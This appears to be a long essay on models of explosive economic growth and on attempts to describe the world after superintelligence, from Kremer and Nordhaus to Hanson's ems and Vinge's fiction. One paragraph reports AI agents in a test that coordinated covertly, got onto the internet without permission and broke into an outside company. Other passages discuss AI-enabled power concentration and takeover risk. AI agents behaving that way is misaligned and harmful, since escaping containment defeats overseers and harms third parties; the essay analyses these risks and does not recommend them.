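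His other test needs less precise data. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, and they did. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is some of the best evidence that larger populations develop more technology, although there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

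In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson modeled world output as three eras of steady exponential growth, where others had fitted a single curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominated. Each transition made growth about 150 to 250 times as fast. Another change of that size would shorten the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson considered this only weak evidence, which is reasonable because it extrapolates from two transitions.

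Forecasters would have less warning of a change if growth happens in separate modes than if it follows a hyperbola. Growth can look steady for centuries and then change within a few doublings, and data from the old mode are little help in predicting when the next one will start.

David Roodman returned to a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but added chance. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention shifts all later growth, so the result is a range of possible histories. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Like Ord, Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and he showed that adding the depletion of natural resources could turn an explosion into a collapse. Growth since about 1970 has also been slower than the model predicts.

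### How much can ancient data support?

Estimates of world population for most of history rest on scattered archaeology and a few early censuses. Estimates of ancient output are mostly these population figures multiplied by a guess at income near subsistence, so the two series are not independent. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* found that both series pointed to a singularity at the same time, 2052 give or take ten years. This agreement is less striking if the output series is largely derived from the population series.

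They also noted that population growth had peaked in 1970, and suggested that the world had already begun the transition to a new regime. That may be right, but under this interpretation both a slowdown and an acceleration would count as evidence for the theory.

The date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity is especially hard to estimate. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later date can fit nearly the same data if the exponent is larger. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports exponents from 0.7 to 1 in later studies, a much wider range than the margin of 0.009 published in 1960 would suggest. That margin allowed for scatter around the chosen curve but not for the possibility that the curve was wrong.

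The hyperbola may also approximate some other law. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives it from an equation in which population raises the growth rate exponentially, by keeping only the first part of that effect. The approximation fails near the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. But population grows even faster under the full equation, so using it would have made the forecast worse. The forecast was wrong because it left out a change in how families behaved.

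### Could AI mend the broken link?

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea that the end of accelerating population growth also ended accelerating economic growth. Output used to produce more people, and some of them became inventors. Industry then began turning its output into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent anything. AI might restore the old loop, because money buys chips, chips run AI researchers, and their discoveries make more money. (The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for whether such a change is under way.)

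The first half of this argument is strong. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, while a newborn needs more than twenty years to become a researcher. If AI systems can do the research, capital can increase the number of researchers much faster than births ever did.

Kremer's simple model assumes that ideas never get harder to find, so twenty times as many researchers should make technology grow twenty times as fast. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. A shortage of researchers therefore can't be the whole reason why growth stopped accelerating.

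These figures allow a rough estimate of *r*, the returns to research effort. A 23-fold rise is about 4.5 doublings. If productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year for eighty years, it doubled about 1.7 times, which makes *r* roughly 0.4. If output rose only in proportion to productivity, each round of the restored loop would be weaker than the last. For computer chips, research effort rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5, easily enough for acceleration if better chips could supply the researchers.

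So AI could plausibly restart accelerating growth in some technologies without doing so in the whole economy. The economy-wide figure might be too pessimistic, because AI could also take over ordinary production, and output would then rise faster than productivity alone. But the old loop broke because parents spent their rising incomes on things other than more children, and the new one could break in a similar way if investors or governments spent the returns from AI on something other than more AI research. That could happen long before chips reached any physical limit.

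## Which economic and social models would fail

If AI earned money that funded more AI research, this feedback loop would run through the whole economy. Economists study such loops with growth models, most of which treat people as an input that nobody can manufacture. If AI systems and robots could do all human work, this assumption would be false, and some well-known results that depend on it would fail. Other results would still hold because they don't depend on who does the work.

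### Workers that factories can build

The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. If α has a typical value of one-third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. A country therefore can't keep getting richer just by building machines. In the long run, its income per person depends on how fast technology improves.

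Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens when machines can do every task. Labour then drops out of the equation, leaving Y = A × K, so doubling the machines doubles output. After allowing for wear, output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ,

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the share of output that people invest and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that every $3 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, a twentieth of the machinery wears out each year and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Output then grows by 2.7 per cent a year. Once technology has doubled, growth is 9.3 per cent, and after another doubling it is 22.7 per cent. But at 1 per cent a year each doubling takes seventy years, so replacing all workers need not cause a sudden explosion.

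Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In one of their Type II examples, people make all the goods and machines do all the research. Output then becomes infinite if a fixed stock of machines adds more to technology each year than the year before. If it adds the same amount every year, as research on American corn did, growth is only exponential.

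If machines do both production and research, an increase in the difficulty of research delays a Type II explosion but doesn't prevent it. As long as machines are built faster than they wear out, their stock grows exponentially, and so does the number of machine researchers. This keeps technology improving, which makes the machines multiply faster. The low estimate of *r* for the whole economy, about 0.4, therefore doesn't rule out an explosion after full automation. However, the equations leave out land, energy and other inputs that machines can't make more of.

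### Faster growth and falling wages

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how intelligent machines would affect wages. In this model, ordinary computers help people do their jobs, while intelligent machines can take the jobs over. While intelligent machines are too expensive, firms buy none, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, firms build as many as they can use, and no firm will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

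Let *h* be the weight of human labour in production and *c* the weight of computers, including intelligent machines. With Hanson's figures for population growth (1.5 per cent a year), general technology (1 per cent) and computer prices, which halve every two years, output grows at the rate

(0.01 + 0.015h + 0.347c) / (0.5 − c).

Before the change, the weight of human labour, *h*, is 0.25 and the weight of computers, *c*, is 0.02. Afterwards, all of human labour's weight moves to computers. Hanson also considered a case in which a few jobs stay human because customers will pay to be served by a person.

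| Case | *h* | *c* | Growth of output per year | Output doubles in | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines too expensive | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise by about 3% a year |
| Machines do any job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| A few jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months | Rise by about 30% a year |

Growth is extremely fast in both of the last two cases, but wages collapse in one and soar in the other, so a forecaster could be right about growth and still be wrong about whether wages would rise or fall. People who kept a constant share of the capital would get richer even as their wages fell towards nothing.

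Hanson called these figures conservative because the model doesn't let economic growth speed up technological progress. They are generous in another respect, because the model assumes that computer prices keep halving every two years no matter how many computers the economy builds. Hanson also cited an earlier projection, with large uncertainties, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

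Labour's share of income is no easier to forecast. It could stay well above zero even if machines take over nearly all tasks. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and people still receive about two-thirds of all income in the long run. Automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending stops rising, while the few tasks that need people become expensive. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending.

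### Principles that survive

Scarcity would remain even if machines replaced human labour and cost almost nothing. Land, energy and time would still be limited, and someone would have to choose between uses for them. Some services would also be scarce because their value depends on a person providing them. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with this "relational sector" as one candidate for what would stay scarce.

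Accounting identities would hold as well. Whatever one person spends, another receives, so if wages fell to 5 per cent of all income, the owners of capital and land would receive the other 95 per cent. A common fear is that workers who lose their wages will stop buying things and bring the economy down. Imas noted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that the forecasts of AI-driven growth collected by Tom Cunningham were all positive, and that the economics papers behind them didn't discuss such a collapse. The lost wages would become somebody else's income, but the identity doesn't guarantee that the new owners would spend or invest it. If they hoarded it, output could fall as it does in an ordinary recession.

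The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 contracts or mend 20 roofs in a day, while a person can write one contract or mend one roof. The person should mend roofs, where the machine's advantage is smaller. If machines are scarce and cost $2,000 a day to rent, mending a roof by machine costs $100, so the person can earn up to $100 a day. If anyone can rent a machine for $20 a day, mending a roof costs $1, and the person should still mend roofs but can't live on the pay. Similarly, horses kept a comparative advantage in some jobs after cars arrived, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover their feed. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that they will earn any particular wage.

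### When one-tenth of the work stays slow

These models change a great deal if machines can do most tasks but not all. Suppose a firm needs ten days to design, test and approve a product, one step after another, and AI does nine days of this work instantly. The product still takes one day, so the firm is at most ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* of the time disappears, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). Raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent raises the speed-up from 10 to 100 times, so automating the last few tasks can matter more than automating all the earlier ones.

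An economy is more flexible than a fixed sequence of steps, because firms can use more of whatever has become cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). If tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same tenfold limit as the ten-day project. The two economists prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes it harder to substitute one task for another.

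| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine-tenths of everything | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The middle row stands for all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer. (The published draft gives a gain of 18 per cent for σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19.) The gain is surprisingly small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, partly because the calculation keeps the amount of other work fixed, as if the people and machines no longer needed for computer work sat idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1.5, and the total gain would be 78 per cent instead of 19. In practice only some would move, since an accountant would need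 time to retrain as an electrician.

There is good historical evidence for bottlenecks of this kind. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated. Physical limits can cause bottlenecks even after full automation. Power plants, for example, can't become a hundred billion times more efficient, because thermodynamics sets a maximum.

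### How slow could an explosion be?

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

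The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In the slower version of the model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything, and falls to a low rate if they can never do 3 per cent of tasks. Yet the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecaster in this model could predict the next few decades well but could not tell from the growth data whether an explosion would follow.

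The figures are fragile. An earlier draft put the gain in 2060 at 19 per cent instead of 13. The two economists measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to estimate the automated share of a list of tasks in different years. In their main results, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

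Other economists and forecasters expect bottlenecks to matter less. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument in favour was that companies can invest to expand a workforce of AI systems, but not a human one. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* quotes their conclusion that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is not justified. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method.

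Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* uses simulations to reach a similar position. Adding obstacles such as cautious investors and workers who are slow to change jobs reduced growth by less than the researchers had expected. They reject near-certainty in either direction about whether growth will explode. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

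AI research could also accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so, because the research loop requires only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities "narrow" and the ones that help to produce goods and services "broad".

In August 2026, the economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen in a bet on rapid economic growth, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll's side loses if American output per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured against the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The odds imply a 20 per cent probability of such growth, though presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks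 it is lower.

Output is an imperfect measure for such a bet. Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. If computing makes up 2 per cent of spending and its quantity doubles in a year, the doubling adds about 2 percentage points to growth. If the price of computing then falls so far that its share drops to 0.2 per cent, another doubling adds only 0.2 points. MacAskill's side could therefore lose even if AI had transformed much of daily life.

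### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an approaching explosion in American data. He defined "singularity" as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. He thought AI would differ from earlier machines, which multiplied what workers could do, because it could replace workers entirely. For example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when a drone needs none.

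In Nordhaus's model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, computers and software take a growing share of the economy and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, scarce labour holds growth back. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, growth becomes explosive after about seventy years. Wages also rise explosively, but almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

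| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
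| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | It had fallen slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | The share was rising slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | No hidden acceleration in industries outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The version of his paper published in 2021 has seven tests. According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, five of them fail and the other two put the singularity more than a century away.

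Newer figures mostly support these verdicts. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity at 0.4 to 0.5, well below the threshold. They put capital's share of income in American private business at 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when this share reaches about 80 per cent. If the share kept rising at its 2000 to 2023 rate, it would reach that level around 2120, later than his own estimate of 2100. The share of computers and software in all capital may now be rising faster, since Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are investing a larger fraction of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

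The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way when the data ended, but much weaker evidence about what happens after AI can do most jobs. Data up to 2023 come from an economy in which AI could do few jobs without help, and extrapolating a straight line can't predict an acceleration. The tests also apply to only one mechanism. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that innovation never speeds up in Nordhaus's model, so the tests could miss an explosion that began with faster research.

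Jones and Tonetti show that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, depends on which tasks machines can do. Past estimates describe an economy where firms could buy better tractors but not artificial managers. If AI widens the range of tasks machines can do, the elasticity may change and those estimates may no longer hold.

### The Lucas critique

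In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that economic relationships estimated under one government policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the 1960s, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. But once people came to expect higher inflation, they built it into their wage demands and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. Lucas advised basing forecasts on things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what technology can do.

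In Hanson's model, wages rise by the same percentage as output per person only until machines take over human work. An economist who had confirmed this relation in a century of earlier data, and who correctly forecast the later growth of 45 per cent a year, would expect wages to rise by more than 40 per cent a year, but they would halve every two years. A model with a separate term for machine workers avoids this error, which no amount of data from the old economy could have corrected.

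AI makes Lucas's advice harder to follow because it changes technology, one of the things he took as fixed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti. They use studies of human research to set two numbers in their model, which describe how research responds to effort and to past discoveries. AI might raise both by helping scientists choose better experiments and combine results from distant fields. Coey adds that firms would direct research at whatever tasks were holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines equally at every task. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

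The objection also applies to the optimists' estimates of *r* from the history of AI software, which are based on the work of human researchers who had more chips every year. If AI can change the returns to research, it might lower them by using up the easy ideas that machines are good at finding.

The Lucas critique supports Vinge's claim that old models can fail even when they fit the past perfectly, but not the claim that nobody can replace them. Lucas wanted economists to build models from more basic assumptions, and the models of Hanson and of Aghion and colleagues are attempts to do so. They show which facts to look for, such as whether people still do any jobs and who owns the machines. But these models assume that people or firms make the decisions. If AI systems came to run the economy for their own purposes, past data on human consumers would be little help. Vinge's case is therefore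 much stronger if AI systems become independent actors than if they remain property.

### Slow institutions and unequal minds

Models of society make similar assumptions about how quickly organisations change and how able their members are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the older models in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around small electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They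 also distinguish a system's ability from its power, and argue that people can withhold power from capable systems.

There is a lot of evidence that adoption is slow. Most executives say AI has not yet affected their firm's productivity or employment, and Storm's *Russell's Teapot* cites a figure of about 80 per cent even for firms that actively use generative AI. The economist Eli Dourado, in an essay reposted as *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, recalls watching one frame of video per second over a dial-up modem and wrongly deciding that online video would never work. He would have been right to say that it would never contribute much to economic growth. He thinks law, regulation and custom hold back some of the largest sectors more than technological limits do.

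Unlike electricity, AI systems might do some of the work of reorganising a workplace themselves, and a system that can use the same software and email as an office worker needs less new equipment than an electric motor did. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to hospitals and building sites than to work that people already do on computers. Surveys of the past three years can't show which side is right, because both sides expect small effects while people still have to supervise the systems closely.

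Chan and colleagues argue that rival states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far better than the rest at planning and acting. A legislature can restrain a president because its members can understand what the president is doing and respond in time. A state with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, perhaps first in cyberattacks, and rivals who feared this might strike early. A small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a ruler who had automated the army and the civil service would need fewer people to cooperate and would have less to fear if they refused.

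The important inequality is between groups of people with different AI systems. Suppose a government ministry uses AI to draft 10,000 regulations a month, and a parliamentary committee can read 100. The committee has lost control of the ministry, even if no law has changed. If the committee gets an equally good system, it can check all 10,000. But if both systems come from the same company, the committee is relying on a supplier it may also need to check. Chan and colleagues accept that spreading AI to many actors could preserve the balance of power, and that AI could make the world more stable where it helps defenders more than attackers.

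AI could put institutions under severe strain before it spreads through the economy. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this required any firm to reorganise its work first. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect more such cases. Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI because nearly every link in a chain of production has to improve before output rises much, but an attacker who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Growth could therefore stay close to 2 per cent even as institutions struggled.

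Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if hospitals, courts and factories still took many years to adopt AI systems that were already cheap and clearly better than people. It would also gain support if rival companies and states kept catching up with the leader within months, and if auditors with ordinary tools could still find serious faults in the best systems. Chan and colleagues' view would gain support if the leader pulled further ahead and nobody could catch up, particularly if it then began to win disputes that it used to lose. Their view would also gain support if regulators could no longer check a company's work without that company's own AI. Observers could see some of these signs years before any effect appeared in economic growth figures.

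## Attempts to describe the world after superintelligence

If nobody can forecast the world after superintelligence, attempts to describe it should fail, and how they fail may show what the obstacle is. Science-fiction writers, including Vinge, were among the first to try.

### The story nobody could write

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it in 1966. Its hero is Norman, a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. Norman accidentally gains access to every file the American government holds. He escapes from the country's most secure base and works out that a Soviet spy ring exists, but his mind breaks down when he gets too far from his computer. Vinge planned to follow this with the "important" story, about the first human with such a link.

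In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), the blogger James Wallace Harris repeats an anecdote that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected this sequel because nobody could write it. Vinge says in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he never wrote the sequel, but that he once tried "something similar". Campbell turned that down, telling him "you can't write this story" and that nobody else could either. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. Norman fits this advice because, although he knows an enormous amount, he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and gets his escape plans from adventure stories.

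Harris calls Campbell's view silly, since Campbell's magazine had described space travel and atomic bombs before either existed. He also lists stories that portray superior minds. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a janitor with a very low IQ into a genius, and in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetically engineered people get ahead because they need less sleep. But these characters are at the top of the human range or slightly above it, and Harris found Arthur C. Clarke's far more advanced superhumans almost impossible to imagine. His examples therefore support Campbell's view about as much as they refute it.

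Yudkowsky's explanation is that characters can't be much smarter than their authors. The wiki entry *Vinge's Law* lists some ways to cheat. An author can plant useful objects in earlier chapters, choose only problems that the character can solve, and decide that a clever-sounding plan will work. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks help portray a fast mind, but they don't help much with a mind that has better ideas than the author. They don't help forecasters either, because nobody can simply decide that a plan will work in the real world.

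### Ways round the wall

By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers in general had reached a limit in describing the future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a posthuman age, and he now thought the same of empires within the solar system. Ten years later he told Blaschke that this was sad, because neither he nor his readers were posthuman.

He also described some ways round the problem. A writer can invent a disaster that sends civilisation back to a lower level of technology, so that the future remains describable. The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skip the singularity. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, they travel from the near to the far future using stasis fields, which stop time for whoever is inside. For his later novels about the "Zones of Thought", Vinge made superhuman intelligence impossible in certain parts of the galaxy, and even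 human-level intelligence impossible in one region, the Unthinking Depths. In Lightspeed's *Interview: Vernor Vinge*, he admitted that this was "a magical assumption", made to get round the limits that the singularity seemed to place on writers.

All these devices keep superintelligence away from the main characters. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* uses no such device and follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. Vinge called it probably the most courageous attempt to write about the singularity, but he recalled Stross saying that the chapters set in the 2070s were no longer a serious claim about what the world would be like.

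Part of the difficulty is that a novel needs characters whose choices readers can follow and a lot of invented detail. A forecast that energy use will rise a hundredfold needs neither. The failures of novelists are therefore good evidence that nobody can describe daily life after superintelligence in detail, but weak evidence that nobody can forecast anything about it.

Vinge made some broad forecasts himself. In 1993 he expected the posthuman world to have many uses for machines of roughly human ability, because larger minds would need competent components. He also argued that a mind must grow to live forever, because one of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

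The first half of the argument about immortality is sound for a mind with a finite memory. If its memory holds *n* bits, it has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, enough to avoid an exact repeat for far longer than the universe has existed. A mind might seem repetitive much sooner, but we can't tell when from the argument, and Vinge's figure of a few thousand years is a guess.

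### An economy of copied people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson made the most sustained attempt to describe a world after such a change. He imagined an economy run by "ems", short for emulations. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and run a computer model with the same connections. The em would think like the original person, but a company could copy it a million times. Hanson expected that ems would replace people in most jobs, perhaps within a century, and that the world economy would then double every few weeks.

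In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulation works and becomes cheap, then uses standard theories from physics, computer science and economics to work out what would follow. The book's publicity presents it as an answer to people who say that nobody can know the future after such a disruptive technology. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, suggests "science fiction without any characters" as a possible description of the book.

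His forecast that wages fall close to subsistence shows how the method works. With invented numbers, the argument runs as follows:

1. An em accountant costs $5,000 a year to run, and clients pay $60,000 a year for its work.
2. Anyone who makes another copy and finds it clients gains $55,000 a year, so people make more copies.
3. A copy needs no childhood or training. If the number of copies doubles every month, one accountant becomes more than a million in twenty months.
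4. The growing supply pushes down the price of accounting. Making another copy stops being worthwhile only when a year's work sells for about $5,000, the cost of running an em.
5. Human accountants must then work for about $5,000 a year too, or find something else to do.

Two centuries ago, the economist Thomas Malthus expected human populations to grow until wages fell to subsistence, and Kremer's model assumes the same. Human births are too slow to keep wages down when technology improves quickly, but ems (software emulations of human brains) could be copied fast enough to do so. They would earn just enough to pay for their hardware and electricity.

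As in Hanson's earlier model of machine workers, humans could still do well if they owned capital. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who expected growing abundance. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objects that the real division is between capital and labour. A human who owned nothing would earn the same wages as the ems but could not live as cheaply.

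The argument requires only one suitable person in each occupation to accept such low pay, since copies of that person could fill every post. It also requires that nobody restrict copying. If a law allowed only a thousand em accountants, their work could stay expensive, and whoever held the licences would collect the difference.

### Slaves, volunteers and stranger minds

In a 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson used words strangely and made the book sound more shocking than it was, since it predicts a great life for biological humans. He also thought the book tacitly treats ems as fully human. In another Econlib post, he estimated that only about 2 per cent of the book deals with biological humans, and said an author neutral on the question would have given them about half. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that six of Caplan's ten objections were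 mainly about language.

Caplan also expected companies to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who would put up with anything, and to treat the copies as slaves. In that case, he said, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong, because no standard theory predicts who gets copied. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that most of the details hardly depend on how docile the copies are. Fast population growth, for example, would lower wages and speed up economic growth either way.

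Hanson is right about wages. An enslaved em earns no wage, but its owner still has to pay for its hardware, so the price of its work falls to the same $5,000. His claims about how ems would live are weaker. Caplan asked why owners wouldn't use pain or hunger to make ems work harder. Supply and demand alone can't answer that, and economics is little help in judging whether an em's life would be worth living.

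They also disagreed about the danger to humans. Ems could run much faster than people, so many generations of ems might pass in one human year. In a later Econlib post, Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of this happening within a year would be about 40 per cent. His figures imply about a hundred generations a year, since

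1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last a year or two. Caplan makes a good point that risks build up faster in a faster society, but his 40 per cent chance of losing everything within a year depends almost entirely on the risk he assumed for each generation. If that risk were 0.01 per cent, the chance would be only 1 per cent.

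Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that he really liked the book, but he worried about a more gradual loss. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argued that an economy can gain efficiency by replacing humans first as workers, then as investors and finally as consumers, until no humans take part. Hanson attributed part of the disagreement to values, since Alexander disliked civilisation moving away from how our forager ancestors lived. Hanson's explanation may be true, but it doesn't address whether Alexander's forecast is correct.

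Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) objects that Hanson's book of the same name is too conservative to deal with later periods, when more unusual minds might dominate. This is the book's most important limit as a test of Vinge's claim. Ems are copies of people, so Hanson could use what social scientists already know about how people work, compete and make friends. They are close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, and Vinge never thought such minds were the hard case. An AI system designed from scratch might not seek status, company or even its own survival.

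The same reviewer doubted Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is so hard to understand that people would copy brains before learning to build it. The doubt looks justified, because in 2026 the most capable AI systems are models trained on huge amounts of data, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Hanson's argument about wages also applies to AI workers, if they can do the jobs and nobody limits their number, because companies can copy a trained AI model as easily as an em. His conclusions about how ems fall in love or retire don't carry over, because they depend on ems being human. *The Age of Em* shows that people can reason about an economy that doubles every few weeks, and that low wages follow from cheap copying and open competition. It can't show that ems will exist or that governments will allow the copying, so readers have to judge those assumptions from other evidence,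 such as progress in brain scanning and how governments have treated other technologies.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse assume much less about the minds involved. They ask what would happen if AI compressed a hundred years of technological progress into ten, and begin by imagining the past century compressed in the same way. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, astronauts would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

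Nobody would notice if everything, including thought, sped up equally, but people and institutions would speed up less than technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the American side would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

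They think such a decade is more likely than not once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. The table compares their estimates of growth after that point with the growth they think such a decade would require.

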